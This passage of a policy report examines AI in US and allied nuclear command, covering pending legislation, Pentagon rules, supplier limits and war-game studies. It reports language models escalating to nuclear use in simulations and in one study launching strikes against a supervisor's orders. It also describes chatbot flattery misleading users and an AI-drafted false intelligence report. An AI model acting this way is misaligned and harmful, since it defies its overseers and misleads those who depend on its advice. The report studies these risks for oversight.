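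In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027 that would forbid the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also create a central record of AI failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House bill has a similar incident programme, so that provision is more likely to survive negotiations than one that appears in only one bill.

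Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a wider ban a week earlier. Her Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, would bar the Pentagon from using AI to select targets for nuclear weapons or to launch them. Other "high-consequence" uses would need realistic tests, a legal review and fallback procedures, followed by written approval from an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Congress would normally get 15 days' notice before deployment, or notice within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances.

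The bill lists nuclear target selection both among the uses that senior officials may approve and among those it forbids. It also mentions NC3 as an example of a high-consequence use, but the categories that the secretary must designate cover only nuclear targeting and launch. A secretary could therefore argue that warning software needs no special approval. Adding "missile warning and attack assessment" to the mandatory list would close that gap.

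Neither proposal had become law by early December. Law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *Defense Readout* (2026) explains that the Senate failed in July to open debate on its defence bill and that both chambers' versions expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress agrees on a final text. If they expire, Democrats, who won both chambers in November, would start again. Jack Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee, and his bill with Chris Coons supplied most of the committee's language on AI, so the nuclear ban may well return if it lapses.

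### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's main internal rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which is the source of the "human judgment" standard and was last revised in January 2023. Senior officials must review many of these weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces field them, although the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive binds Pentagon staff, but the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

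The directive also governs only weapons. Software that labels a radar track as an attack, or drafts a strike plan for the president, does not itself select and engage a target, so the directive barely applies to the parts of NC3 where AI is most likely to be used.

In May 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that he cited the threat from adversaries and lessons from the war with Iran, and that he expected the policy to change more often. The Senate bill would write the existing review into law and spell out what human judgment requires. The requirements include a way for operators to stop the weapon, manual control if the weapon fails, and records of how it chose its targets. The bill would give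 much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration has proposed cutting by two-thirds.

The administration's public statement of 26 February 2026 was weaker still. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He did not mention nuclear weapons, and a later spokesman could drop the assurance without amending any law or policy.

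The table compares these measures by asking whether each would stop AI from drafting the nuclear strike plans from which a president chooses.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Kind of rule | Would it stop AI from drafting strike plans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markey and Lieu bill, 2023 | Not enacted | Binding spending ban | Probably not, since planning software is not a weapon |
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 | In force | Binding inside the Pentagon | No |
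| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | In force | Statement of policy | No |
| Section 1535, fiscal year 2026 | In force | Reporting duty | No |
| Parnell's statement, February 2026 | Public assurance | Statement of policy | No |
| Senate defence bill, fiscal year 2027 | Pending | Binding ban on AI launch decisions | No |
| Gillibrand bill, 2026 | Pending | Binding ban with reporting duties | Yes, if the software selects the targets |

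### Fail-safe reviews

In a fail-safe review, a state looks for ways its nuclear forces could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. The defence ministry usually commissions the review from people who have security clearances but do not run the forces. The United States held its first broad fail-safe review between 1990 and 1992, under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations. The report was mostly secret, but it led the Navy to fit its ballistic missile submarines with devices that prevent the crew from launching until they receive a code from outside.

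Congress ordered a new independent review in the defence act for fiscal year 2022, and the Pentagon commissioned it that year. The review covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and the systems that warn of an attack and assess it. The government does not appear to have published the findings, so outsiders cannot tell how closely the reviewers looked at machine learning.

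A future review could explicitly cover AI. Reviewers would need to trace where the output of each model goes, including models used in ordinary intelligence offices. They could then plant a false report at the start of that chain and see who catches it. They should also check whether crews can still work without the software.

Personnel vetting may also need to change. The US Personnel Reliability Program screens people who work with nuclear weapons. In a paper for a 2026 meeting on AI and nuclear risk, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the program will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. He cites public reports of people whose behaviour changed after they used AI systems. An officer who relies on a chatbot for personal advice may be less able to judge the reliability of one used at work.

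### The Federation of American Scientists' proposals

The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank founded by scientists who built the first atomic bombs, has made the most detailed proposals for domestic oversight. Its work on them began with a workshop in February 2025 for 30 specialists, some from the government. The Federation's *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that the participants knew of no agreed US guidance or metrics for judging proposals to put AI into NC3. The meeting was unclassified, so secret guidance may exist.

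The workshop report recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with simpler alternatives. The armed forces often justify AI as a way to give leaders more time, but a change of doctrine might do this with less risk. For instance, a president who no longer planned to launch on warning would gain far more time than faster software could provide. A procurement office can't make that comparison alone because it doesn't set nuclear strategy.

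A later memo by the Federation of American Scientists proposes that five organizations write a risk assessment framework: Strategic Command; the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the warheads; the research agency DARPA; and the Pentagon's offices for policy and for nuclear deterrence. They would red-team the software and its operators, and measure how often a model invents false information. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework to particular systems.

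Finally, DARPA and the digital office would join the Nuclear Weapons Council, in which the Pentagon and the Energy Department settle requirements and trade-offs for the arsenal. They could join through a subcommittee, which the council can create without a new law. The memo does not estimate the framework's cost, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the memo puts the wider modernization programme at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years. It is probably harder to find people who understand both machine learning and nuclear operations and have the necessary clearances.

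The plan's weak point is who would apply the tests. Strategic Command wants to use the software, and the digital office exists partly to speed up AI adoption, so both have reasons to approve it. The plan leaves out the operational test office, whose job is to judge whether equipment works in realistic conditions. Hays notes that too many organizations still share responsibility for NC3, even though the head of Strategic Command formally leads the whole enterprise. An assessment will change little unless someone has the power to stop a deployment that fails it.

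The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) offers a broader menu of five options, based on a meeting of more than 60 specialists:

- explicit limits on AI in nuclear decisions, which Congress could reinforce through oversight and defence acts
- a testing regime designed for nuclear uses, covering the people as well as the software
- early work on lower-risk tasks such as maintenance, with barriers against gradual expansion
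- regular exchanges among officials, AI developers, laboratories and military operators
- modest international norms and confidence-building measures, instead of waiting for one comprehensive institution

The barriers against expanding a tool's use, which the menu calls "firebreaks", are the most useful addition to current US rules. A tool approved for maintenance could not be used for warning or planning without new review, testing and authorization. Congress could make this a condition of funding. Compliance would be fairly easy to audit by comparing what a tool was approved for with where it was running. However, firebreaks would not stop an analyst from pasting a model's output into a report.

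### What suppliers can refuse

Private companies develop most advanced AI, which gives them a role they never had in warhead design. Their published usage policies, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, forbid customers to use the models to develop nuclear weapons. These policies do not appear to cover nuclear command, and they are written for ordinary customers, while governments negotiate their own terms. Participants in the 2026 meeting wanted companies to adopt an explicit red line against giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

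The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested how effective such limits are. Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the armed forces used Claude on classified networks. In its new AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon told officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own.

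The Washington Post reported that, during the argument, a Pentagon official had asked whether the armed forces could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States. According to the official account, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered that they could call the company to work it out. Anthropic called this false and said it had agreed to missile defence uses. Whichever account is right, the Pentagon has a fair general point that no government can let its warning system depend on a supplier's permission during an attack. A supplier that wants to refuse a use should do so before signing the contract, when the government can still choose another supplier.

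Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies that might expose the armed forces to sabotage. Anthropic sued, and courts issued differing interim rulings in the spring. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The extracts OpenAI published bar its models from directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from taking over other important decisions where either requires a person's approval.

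The OpenAI clause would cover a nuclear launch only because government policy already requires a person to be involved. It adds little where policy doesn't address an issue, as is largely the case with warning software. Because the clause depends on Pentagon policy, it may also weaken if that policy does, although OpenAI has said that the agreement fixes the rules as they stood when it signed. An "any lawful use" clause similarly leaves all limits to legislation, and the only nuclear provision on AI that Congress has enacted is worded as "should not".

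Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of tasks for which another company would supply a model, but it may have had more effect in Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) links the dispute to the Senate committee's bill, the committee's first attempt to regulate these uses. A company's limits can also fail because the most sensitive nuclear networks have no outside connection, so the supplier cannot see what operators ask its model to do.

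Running a model on a closed network would weaken a duty to report problems less than it would weaken a limit on use. Under Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, companies that supply advanced models would have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering that someone had stolen a model or poisoned its training data. They would have seven days to report newly discovered behaviour such as deception or the evasion of safeguards. A company that found such a problem in the commercial version of its model could then warn the people operating the same model on a closed network.

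### Britain, France and China

Britain has no statute on AI in nuclear command and relies on Ministry of Defence policy, which the ministry can change without Parliament's consent. The ministry's AI policy, JSP 936, requires the main defence organizations to name a senior officer responsible for AI. Ministers refuse to discuss AI in nuclear command, so Parliament cannot easily tell how this general policy applies to the submarine force.

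French law is more specific about control of the weapons, though not about AI. The defence code gives the president authority to order nuclear use and sets up a separate system of government checks on the forces. An inspector of nuclear armaments helps ensure that those checks work. France could add AI to the inspector's duties by changing a regulation, which would create a kind of standing fail-safe review. The inspector's findings are secret, however, so foreign governments would learn only that a review was taking place.

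China's published AI rules mostly concern services for the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI exempt organizations that do not offer their models to the public. Its data security law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Any binding rule on AI in nuclear command would presumably come from the commission, which has published none. A Chinese supplier would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to publicly refuse the armed forces and sue them.

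### Can self-regulation reassure a rival?

Sceptics argue that a rule a state can make, interpret and repeal by itself is no assurance to anyone else. The systems involved are classified, so a Chinese official reading the Senate's ban could not tell whether Strategic Command obeyed it. A future Congress could repeal the ban. The president's lawyers might also claim that Congress has no power to tell a commander-in-chief how to transmit orders, although a ban on launch decisions by AI protects the president's authority more than it limits it.

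These objections are strong against policy statements and internal directives but weaker against a public statute. Repealing a law takes votes in both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. Rivals would see this happening, and it would give them early warning, much as an end to missile-test notices would. Spending bans also leave traces in budgets and audits, and people who know of a violation can report it to an inspector general or to Congress.

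The Anthropic dispute gave foreign governments unusual insight into what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers. It is unlikely to have reassured them, since they saw a government punish a company for insisting on limits. But it also showed that an open political system has trouble keeping such disputes private, which makes its public rules somewhat easier to believe. Chinese and Russian rules would be less credible because those governments can more easily keep such disputes private. The United States would therefore be binding itself more visibly than its rivals, though it would give up little by banning AI from making launch decisions.

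Governments could disclose more about their national rules without giving outsiders access to their systems. *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (Williams, 2026) proposes that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states disclose how they assess and manage the risks of new technology. The paper was written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to prevent nuclear war. Under the proposal, an outside group would first collect what is already public, then design a voluntary reporting form. A state might name the office that approves AI for nuclear use and say whether that office is independent of the users. Rivals could see which questions a state left unanswered, even though they could not check every answer.

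Self-regulation offers the least reassurance when AI is used for warning and advice, where few binding rules exist and a rival has the most to fear from a mistake. Congress could start there by requiring, by law, a second, independent source of evidence before any AI-generated warning reaches the president. The law could let the president suspend this requirement in an emergency, provided Congress is told, and could leave sensor details to a classified annex.

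## What experiments show about AI advice in nuclear crises

A law requiring a second source of evidence assumes that AI advice may be wrong and that people under pressure may accept it anyway. Researchers have studied both problems, some by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises and others by watching people work with a machine's advice. Nobody can run an experiment in which a president receives AI advice during a real nuclear crisis, so applying these results to one means extending them beyond the conditions tested.

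### Language models as national leaders

An early and widely cited study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, January 2024), tested five off-the-shelf models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having them make decisions for invented nations. They could choose actions ranging from trade talks to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. Another model acted as umpire and described the consequences. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to start arms races. They rarely used nuclear weapons and chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones.

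Those models are long out of date, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, and that better reasoning did not reduce the danger. Models in that study launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), a widely reported study from King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions, ranging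 from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, which were described in words and not ranked.

The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation. Each has 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Nuclear alerts, threats or demonstrations | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
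| Gemini 3 Flash | 14 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

News reports mostly led with the finding that 95 per cent of the games involved nuclear use. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* explains that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. The figure does not mean that the models chose nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of their decisions, or that most games ended in all-out war. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling.

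Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times through accidents that the game imposed. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher, without telling the opponent that this was unintended. Such accidents occurred in 86 per cent of games. They were random events that Payne had built into the game, although Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, describes them as actions that went beyond what the models' own reasoning supported. Payne counts GPT-5.2's accidental wars in the totals, so the 95 per cent may also include some tactical strikes that no model chose.

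No model made a concession in roughly 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions involved giving something up. The mildest action any model chose was a return to the starting position, which made up 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time after a tactical nuclear strike or a more severe action.

### How much the rules mattered

With only 21 games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent from sampling error alone. The game itself may also have pushed the models towards nuclear use, which is a bigger reason for doubt.

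The scoring favoured escalation. After each turn, the side that had taken the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nuclear attacks damaged both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count deaths. In 1962 Kennedy's secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis. In this game a similar concession would normally have lost a side territory and brought it closer to defeat. The models evidently understood how to win, because Claude remarked in one game that a lead of 3.98 put it close to total victory.

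The instructions added to the pressure. Payne made one side the aggressor in every game and told some aggressors that their opportunity might not come again. Claude's justification for threatening a strategic nuclear attack included both points. Payne also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so Gemini's statement about using its reputation for unpredictability as a tool partly reflected its instructions.

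GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its appearances and won none of its games against other models. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Payne answers the criticism that the historical setting steered the models by pointing out that each model played both countries, and that the same instructions produced very different behaviour, from GPT-5.2's restraint to Claude's steady escalation. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it does not show how much the scoring raised nuclear use among all of them, because every game used the same scoring.

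League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a game with different rules and got very different results. Their models played two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. When they instead told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

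League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from a game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie have blamed the training text, which they say contains a lot of deterrence theory and coercion but few examples of de-escalation. The explanations are compatible but point to different remedies. A military user can quickly change an objective, while correcting a bias from training might require a different model. League and Dawson concede that they ran each version only a few times and cannot tell which explanation is right. They also changed both the goals and the menu of options from Payne's game, so they do not know which change mattered.

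*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, is the largest test so far. It put 151 scenarios to eight American and Chinese models as single questions rather than as a game. It varied the decision-maker's country and the wording, asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear force ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

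Most of these answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, although it was also the likeliest to choose no escalation at all. Part of the contrast with Payne's 95 per cent comes from what each figure counts. An average game in Payne's tournament contained about 31 decisions, and a single nuclear strike was enough for the game to count. If every decision had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one strike would be:

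1 − (1 − 0.019)³¹ = about 45 per cent

To reach 95 per cent, the chance per decision would have to be about 9 per cent, roughly five times higher. This is only a rough guide, because decisions in a real game are not independent and one strike makes another more likely. But it shows that a model that seems restrained when answering one question at a time could still use nuclear weapons in many long crises. The scoring, the assigned roles and a hostile opponent could account for much of the remaining difference.

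Jensen and colleagues were not trying to repeat Payne's tournament, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with the models released later in 2026. So it is unclear whether newer models would behave better or worse under the same rules.

### Unstable answers

The benchmark's most useful result for policy may be that a model's five answers to the same question all matched in only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, so some of the variation may come from the order and some from the randomness with which language models produce text, but neither is a good reason for advice on nuclear weapons to change.

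Each model's answers also depended on which country it was advising. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when that country was North Korea. This might be sound strategic judgment about a weak state that fears invasion, or a stereotype from the training text, and Jensen and colleagues point out that their design cannot distinguish the two. Three models chose nuclear options more often when the scenario described a danger to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

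The task also affects how well models perform. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models' forecasts of events in the real conflict with Iran. The models rated a nuclear detonation highly unlikely and nuclear threats much more plausible, which few human analysts would have disputed. Some did worse on a question about institutions, where they predicted that the war would quickly push Iran into formally leaving its non-proliferation commitments. Forecasting what a government will do differs from winning a game on its behalf, so a model's record at one is weak evidence about the other.

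### How people treat machine advice

Whether a model's advice is too aggressive depends partly on what human advisers would have recommended. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared national security experts with language models by giving both the same crisis between the United States and China. Payne says the models were significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues write more cautiously that the models' responses can be more aggressive, and note that the game had no nuclear options. The game therefore cannot show whether the experts would have been slower to use nuclear weapons. Human players are also an imperfect standard because, as League and Dawson observe, war games encourage people to act more than real crises do.

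A government that keeps people in charge also needs to know how much AI advice would influence them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked members of the public in several countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly wary of the advice, people who knew a little tended to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the best informed. If the same is true of officers, a short introductory course on AI might make automation bias worse. However, the finding may not apply to officers, because missile-warning crews train for years on their equipment and the volunteers faced no consequences for misidentifying an aircraft.

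Defense One (2026) reports on more recent research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, which found that people using language models spent less and less time checking the results. They sometimes followed the AI even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". A Princeton study found that chatbots' tendency to agree with users gave people false confidence in what they already believed. In a crisis, this could be more dangerous than a fixed bias, because a chatbot might encourage a leader whether they were inclined to strike or to wait.

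Identifying aircraft or answering questions with a chatbot is very different from judging a missile warning. The Nuclear Biscuit, a virtual-reality simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, is closer to that task. A volunteer plays the president, who receives a report of incoming missiles and has only minutes to choose among a few options. The simulation was not designed to measure the effect of AI advice. To do that, researchers would have to tell some volunteers that a warning was the judgment of software and others that the same warning was the judgment of an officer, and make some of the warnings false. They should also give some volunteers a second, conflicting source of evidence, like the one Stanislav Petrov had in 1983.

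### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the most prominent real case, US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because of a false intelligence report. CNN reported the incident on 18 September in Lillis and Cohen's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) and the other published accounts retell CNN's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

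According to CNN, the report claimed that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four unnamed sources told CNN the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial or government chatbot.

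The Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied the story. It did not answer CNN's questions, and an official later told the Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

Several sources therefore support the claim that a false report written with AI led the military to prepare an operation. The claim that it nearly caused a war is much weaker, because it rests on one person's opinion about how China would have responded to a boarding. China might only have protested. War on the Rocks repeated the claim as an example of the dangers of AI but offered no further evidence.

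The incident also differs from the experiments. The chatbot got a fact wrong but, as far as is known, did not recommend force. People decided what to do. The officers did not knowingly defer to a machine, since the report looked like ordinary intelligence and officials discovered AI's role only when they examined the report shortly before the operation. An experiment that tells participants which advice comes from AI would miss this problem. A rule that keeps a human in the loop would also miss it, because people were involved at every step.

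### From a game to a command post

Payne does not claim that the tournament predicts what governments will do. The paper states that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and calls its scenarios deliberately artificial. In a blog post, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne explains that the aim was to understand both what the models did and why. According to Jacobs, Payne thinks the study does not prove that current systems are dangerous but makes oversight more urgent.

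A system built for a command post would probably do something narrower than play a president, such as summarize reports or list options. Its developers could require every list of options to include waiting for more data and contacting the enemy's leaders. The experiments suggest that such instructions would have some effect, because changes in objective, wording and language have all altered models' answers. But the same sensitivity is dangerous once the system is in use, because an officer who asks how to win, instead of how to end the crisis, might get very different advice without realizing that the question caused the difference.

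The armed forces may use commercial models rather than wait for purpose-built systems. A former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". If that is accurate, tests of commercial models are more relevant to military use than their critics assume, at least for ordinary intelligence work. The tests still provide very little evidence about the software that identifies missiles from infrared or radar data, which works differently and does a different task.

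Time pressure could lead officers to rely on an AI model most when its advice is least restrained. Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy researcher at Princeton, as saying that military planners may have stronger incentives to rely on AI when time is extremely short. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 was most aggressive when it faced a deadline. Those deadlines differ from the time pressure in a real crisis, however. They were turn limits after which the losing side could not recover, whereas a president facing a missile warning has minutes to decide and the warning may be a false alarm.

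Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that no war game using language models should inform planning, doctrine or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, which others can check, that the game is safe for that purpose. For now, Matlin would use open-ended games only to stress-test AI agents that might influence decisions. Among other dangers, he warns that a model acting as umpire may itself escalate a crisis, because it determines what happens as well as what the players attempt. Rivera and colleagues' game was open to this problem. Payne avoided it with a fixed formula, but the formula rewarded escalation.

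League and Dawson are more optimistic about war games with AI players. They argue that games need to include AI because it will probably inform security decisions, and that researchers should run these games many times, changing one variable at a time. That would be a clear improvement on tests with a handful of runs. It would not remove Matlin's objection to using the results as a guide to policy, because repeating an unrealistic game makes the results more precise without making them more relevant to a real crisis. A failure in a game is more informative than a success, because it proves that a model can give dangerous advice in at least one setting, whereas a success does not show that the model is safe in others.

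### Policy questions the evidence can settle

The evidence is strong enough to reject using current general-purpose models as unsupervised advisers on nuclear use. Models often give different advice when asked the same question again, and a leader who asked only once would have no way of knowing this. The conclusion does not depend on the 95 per cent figure or on any view of the right answer in a crisis.

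Experiments can also settle some of what an acceptance test should include. Testers should repeat each question, shuffle the options and change the country, the objective and the deadline. A single set of conditions is not enough, because a tester who ran only the games without deadlines would have considered GPT-5.2 the most cautious of the three models. Testers should also allow free-form answers, because a menu may leave out the advice a model would otherwise give.

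The case for labelling intelligence reports that AI helped write is reasonably good, although it rests on one incident that the Pentagon has not confirmed. Labels are easy to add, and in this incident one could have prompted officials to check the report before aircraft took off. Experiments could test how well labels work, since people may learn to ignore them if nearly every report has one.

None of these experiments measures the probability that AI advice will cause a nuclear war, and a government that quoted the 95 per cent figure as that probability would be misusing it. They also do not show whether a well-trained staff makes better or worse nuclear decisions with AI support than without it. Testing that would require comparing staff with and without AI in the same crisis, including false warnings. A legislature deciding whether AI may draft nuclear strike plans can reasonably ask the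 armed forces to produce this comparison first, because they are proposing to change a process that already works without AI.

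## Paying for research on AI and nuclear stability

Research investment means that a government or foundation spends money to reduce an uncertainty before armed forces field a system or states agree on a rule. For example, it could fund a study comparing military staffs with and without AI in the same simulated crises. This option demands less of a state than the others do, because the state promises nothing to a rival and gives up nothing it already has. The danger is that a government will fund studies instead of making a decision.

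### Questions that could change a policy

The research falls into four areas: technical reliability, human decision-making, rivals' perceptions and doctrine, and tools for verification or disarmament. A study in any of these areas matters to policy only if at least one of its possible results would change what a government does.

The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) lists technical needs for reliability, including standards for models trained on simulated data and backup algorithms trained on different data to do the same task. If tests showed that a model and its backup often made the same mistake, a law requiring a second source of evidence for a warning should specify a different kind of sensor.

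A government needs to know whether trained crews catch false AI warnings when they have only minutes to decide. If crews caught fewer false warnings with the software than without it, the armed forces should keep it off their screens. The Future of Life Institute's list also includes the opposite failing, too little trust in a system that is right. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025) reports that project participants concluded after an April 2025 workshop that policy, military and technical specialists urgently needed war games designed around AI in NC3.

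Research on perceptions could show which American AI systems Chinese officials fear most. If they worry about software that tracks mobile launchers but not about software that filters false alarms, the United States could offer assurances about the tracking software and keep the filtering software. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states jointly identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilizing.

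In *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues (2023) imagined how the United States, Russia and China might use AI in their nuclear forces in about 2035. They held two one-day workshops in which specialists discussed how these forces might interact in a crisis. Considering the three countries together can reveal dangers that a study of one would miss, although specialists can only guess how a Russian or Chinese leader would react.

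Verification research could usefully examine whether inspectors could confirm that a launch gate was in use without learning how the rest of the command post worked. If they could, a ban on automated launch would be easier to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two researchers at a US national laboratory, argues that arms control specialists cannot solve such problems without AI researchers, and that the research is falling critically behind military adoption of AI.

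The Federation of American Scientists notes that several public reports cover AI's effect on strategic stability, but that there is less research on the weaknesses of the AI systems. This is probably partly because outside researchers can read a rival's military journals and interview its experts, but cannot test a classified warning system. Private funders can therefore support studies of doctrine and perceptions more easily than tests of real systems, most of which governments will have to pay for.

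### Who pays

Governments have funded much of the public research, often without publishing the amounts. The German foreign office paid for the research, workshops and publications behind Su and colleagues' study. The US State Department's arms control bureau commissioned McDonnell and colleagues' work from CNA, a research organization in Virginia. The bureau also funded a project on Chinese, French, Russian and British views of AI in nuclear decisions, which produced the European Leadership Network's *UK thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) and three companion bibliographies.

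The UK Ministry of Defence's *Nuclear Deterrence Fund* describes a £3.3 million pilot programme that began in September 2024. Five of its nine projects concern Russia. None of the nine has AI in its title, but one, on the future "information environment" and British nuclear decisions, may well cover it. The ministry's *Research Objectives and Areas of Interest* also invites work on the psychology of nuclear decision-making and on the opportunities that new technologies offer for deterrence. A typical award is between £50,000 and £125,000 per institution per year, which would pay for one or two researchers but not for a large experiment with military crews.

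The Carnegie Corporation of New York is the largest foundation funder of nuclear security work and has awarded about $180 million since 1983. Its *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2025) lists seven projects on how new technology affects nuclear risk. One is a $500,000 grant for the Rhode Island School of Design to study nuclear decision-making in a crisis.

Carnegie also leads a group of funders that started with $10.2 million to spend over two years, according to Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* (2025). The other original backers were Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge. The group chose 12 projects from nearly 500 applications, as announced in January 2026 in the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Three concern nuclear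 weapons or escalation in space, and none has AI in its title. The most relevant is a Perry World House project on confidence-building measures between the United States and China, which covers emerging technologies and received $385,000.

Groups that work mainly on AI have also contributed. The Future of Life Institute gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million, according to the federation's *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). The grant also covered biology, cyber security and autonomous weapons, and it helped pay for the 2026 meeting that produced the federation's five policy options.

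Participants in that meeting said that policymakers often did not understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers did not know how nuclear forces operate. A $400,000 grant addresses part of this problem by funding a two-year programme to teach 25 to 30 mid-career participants about both subjects, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025).

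### The Firebreaks project

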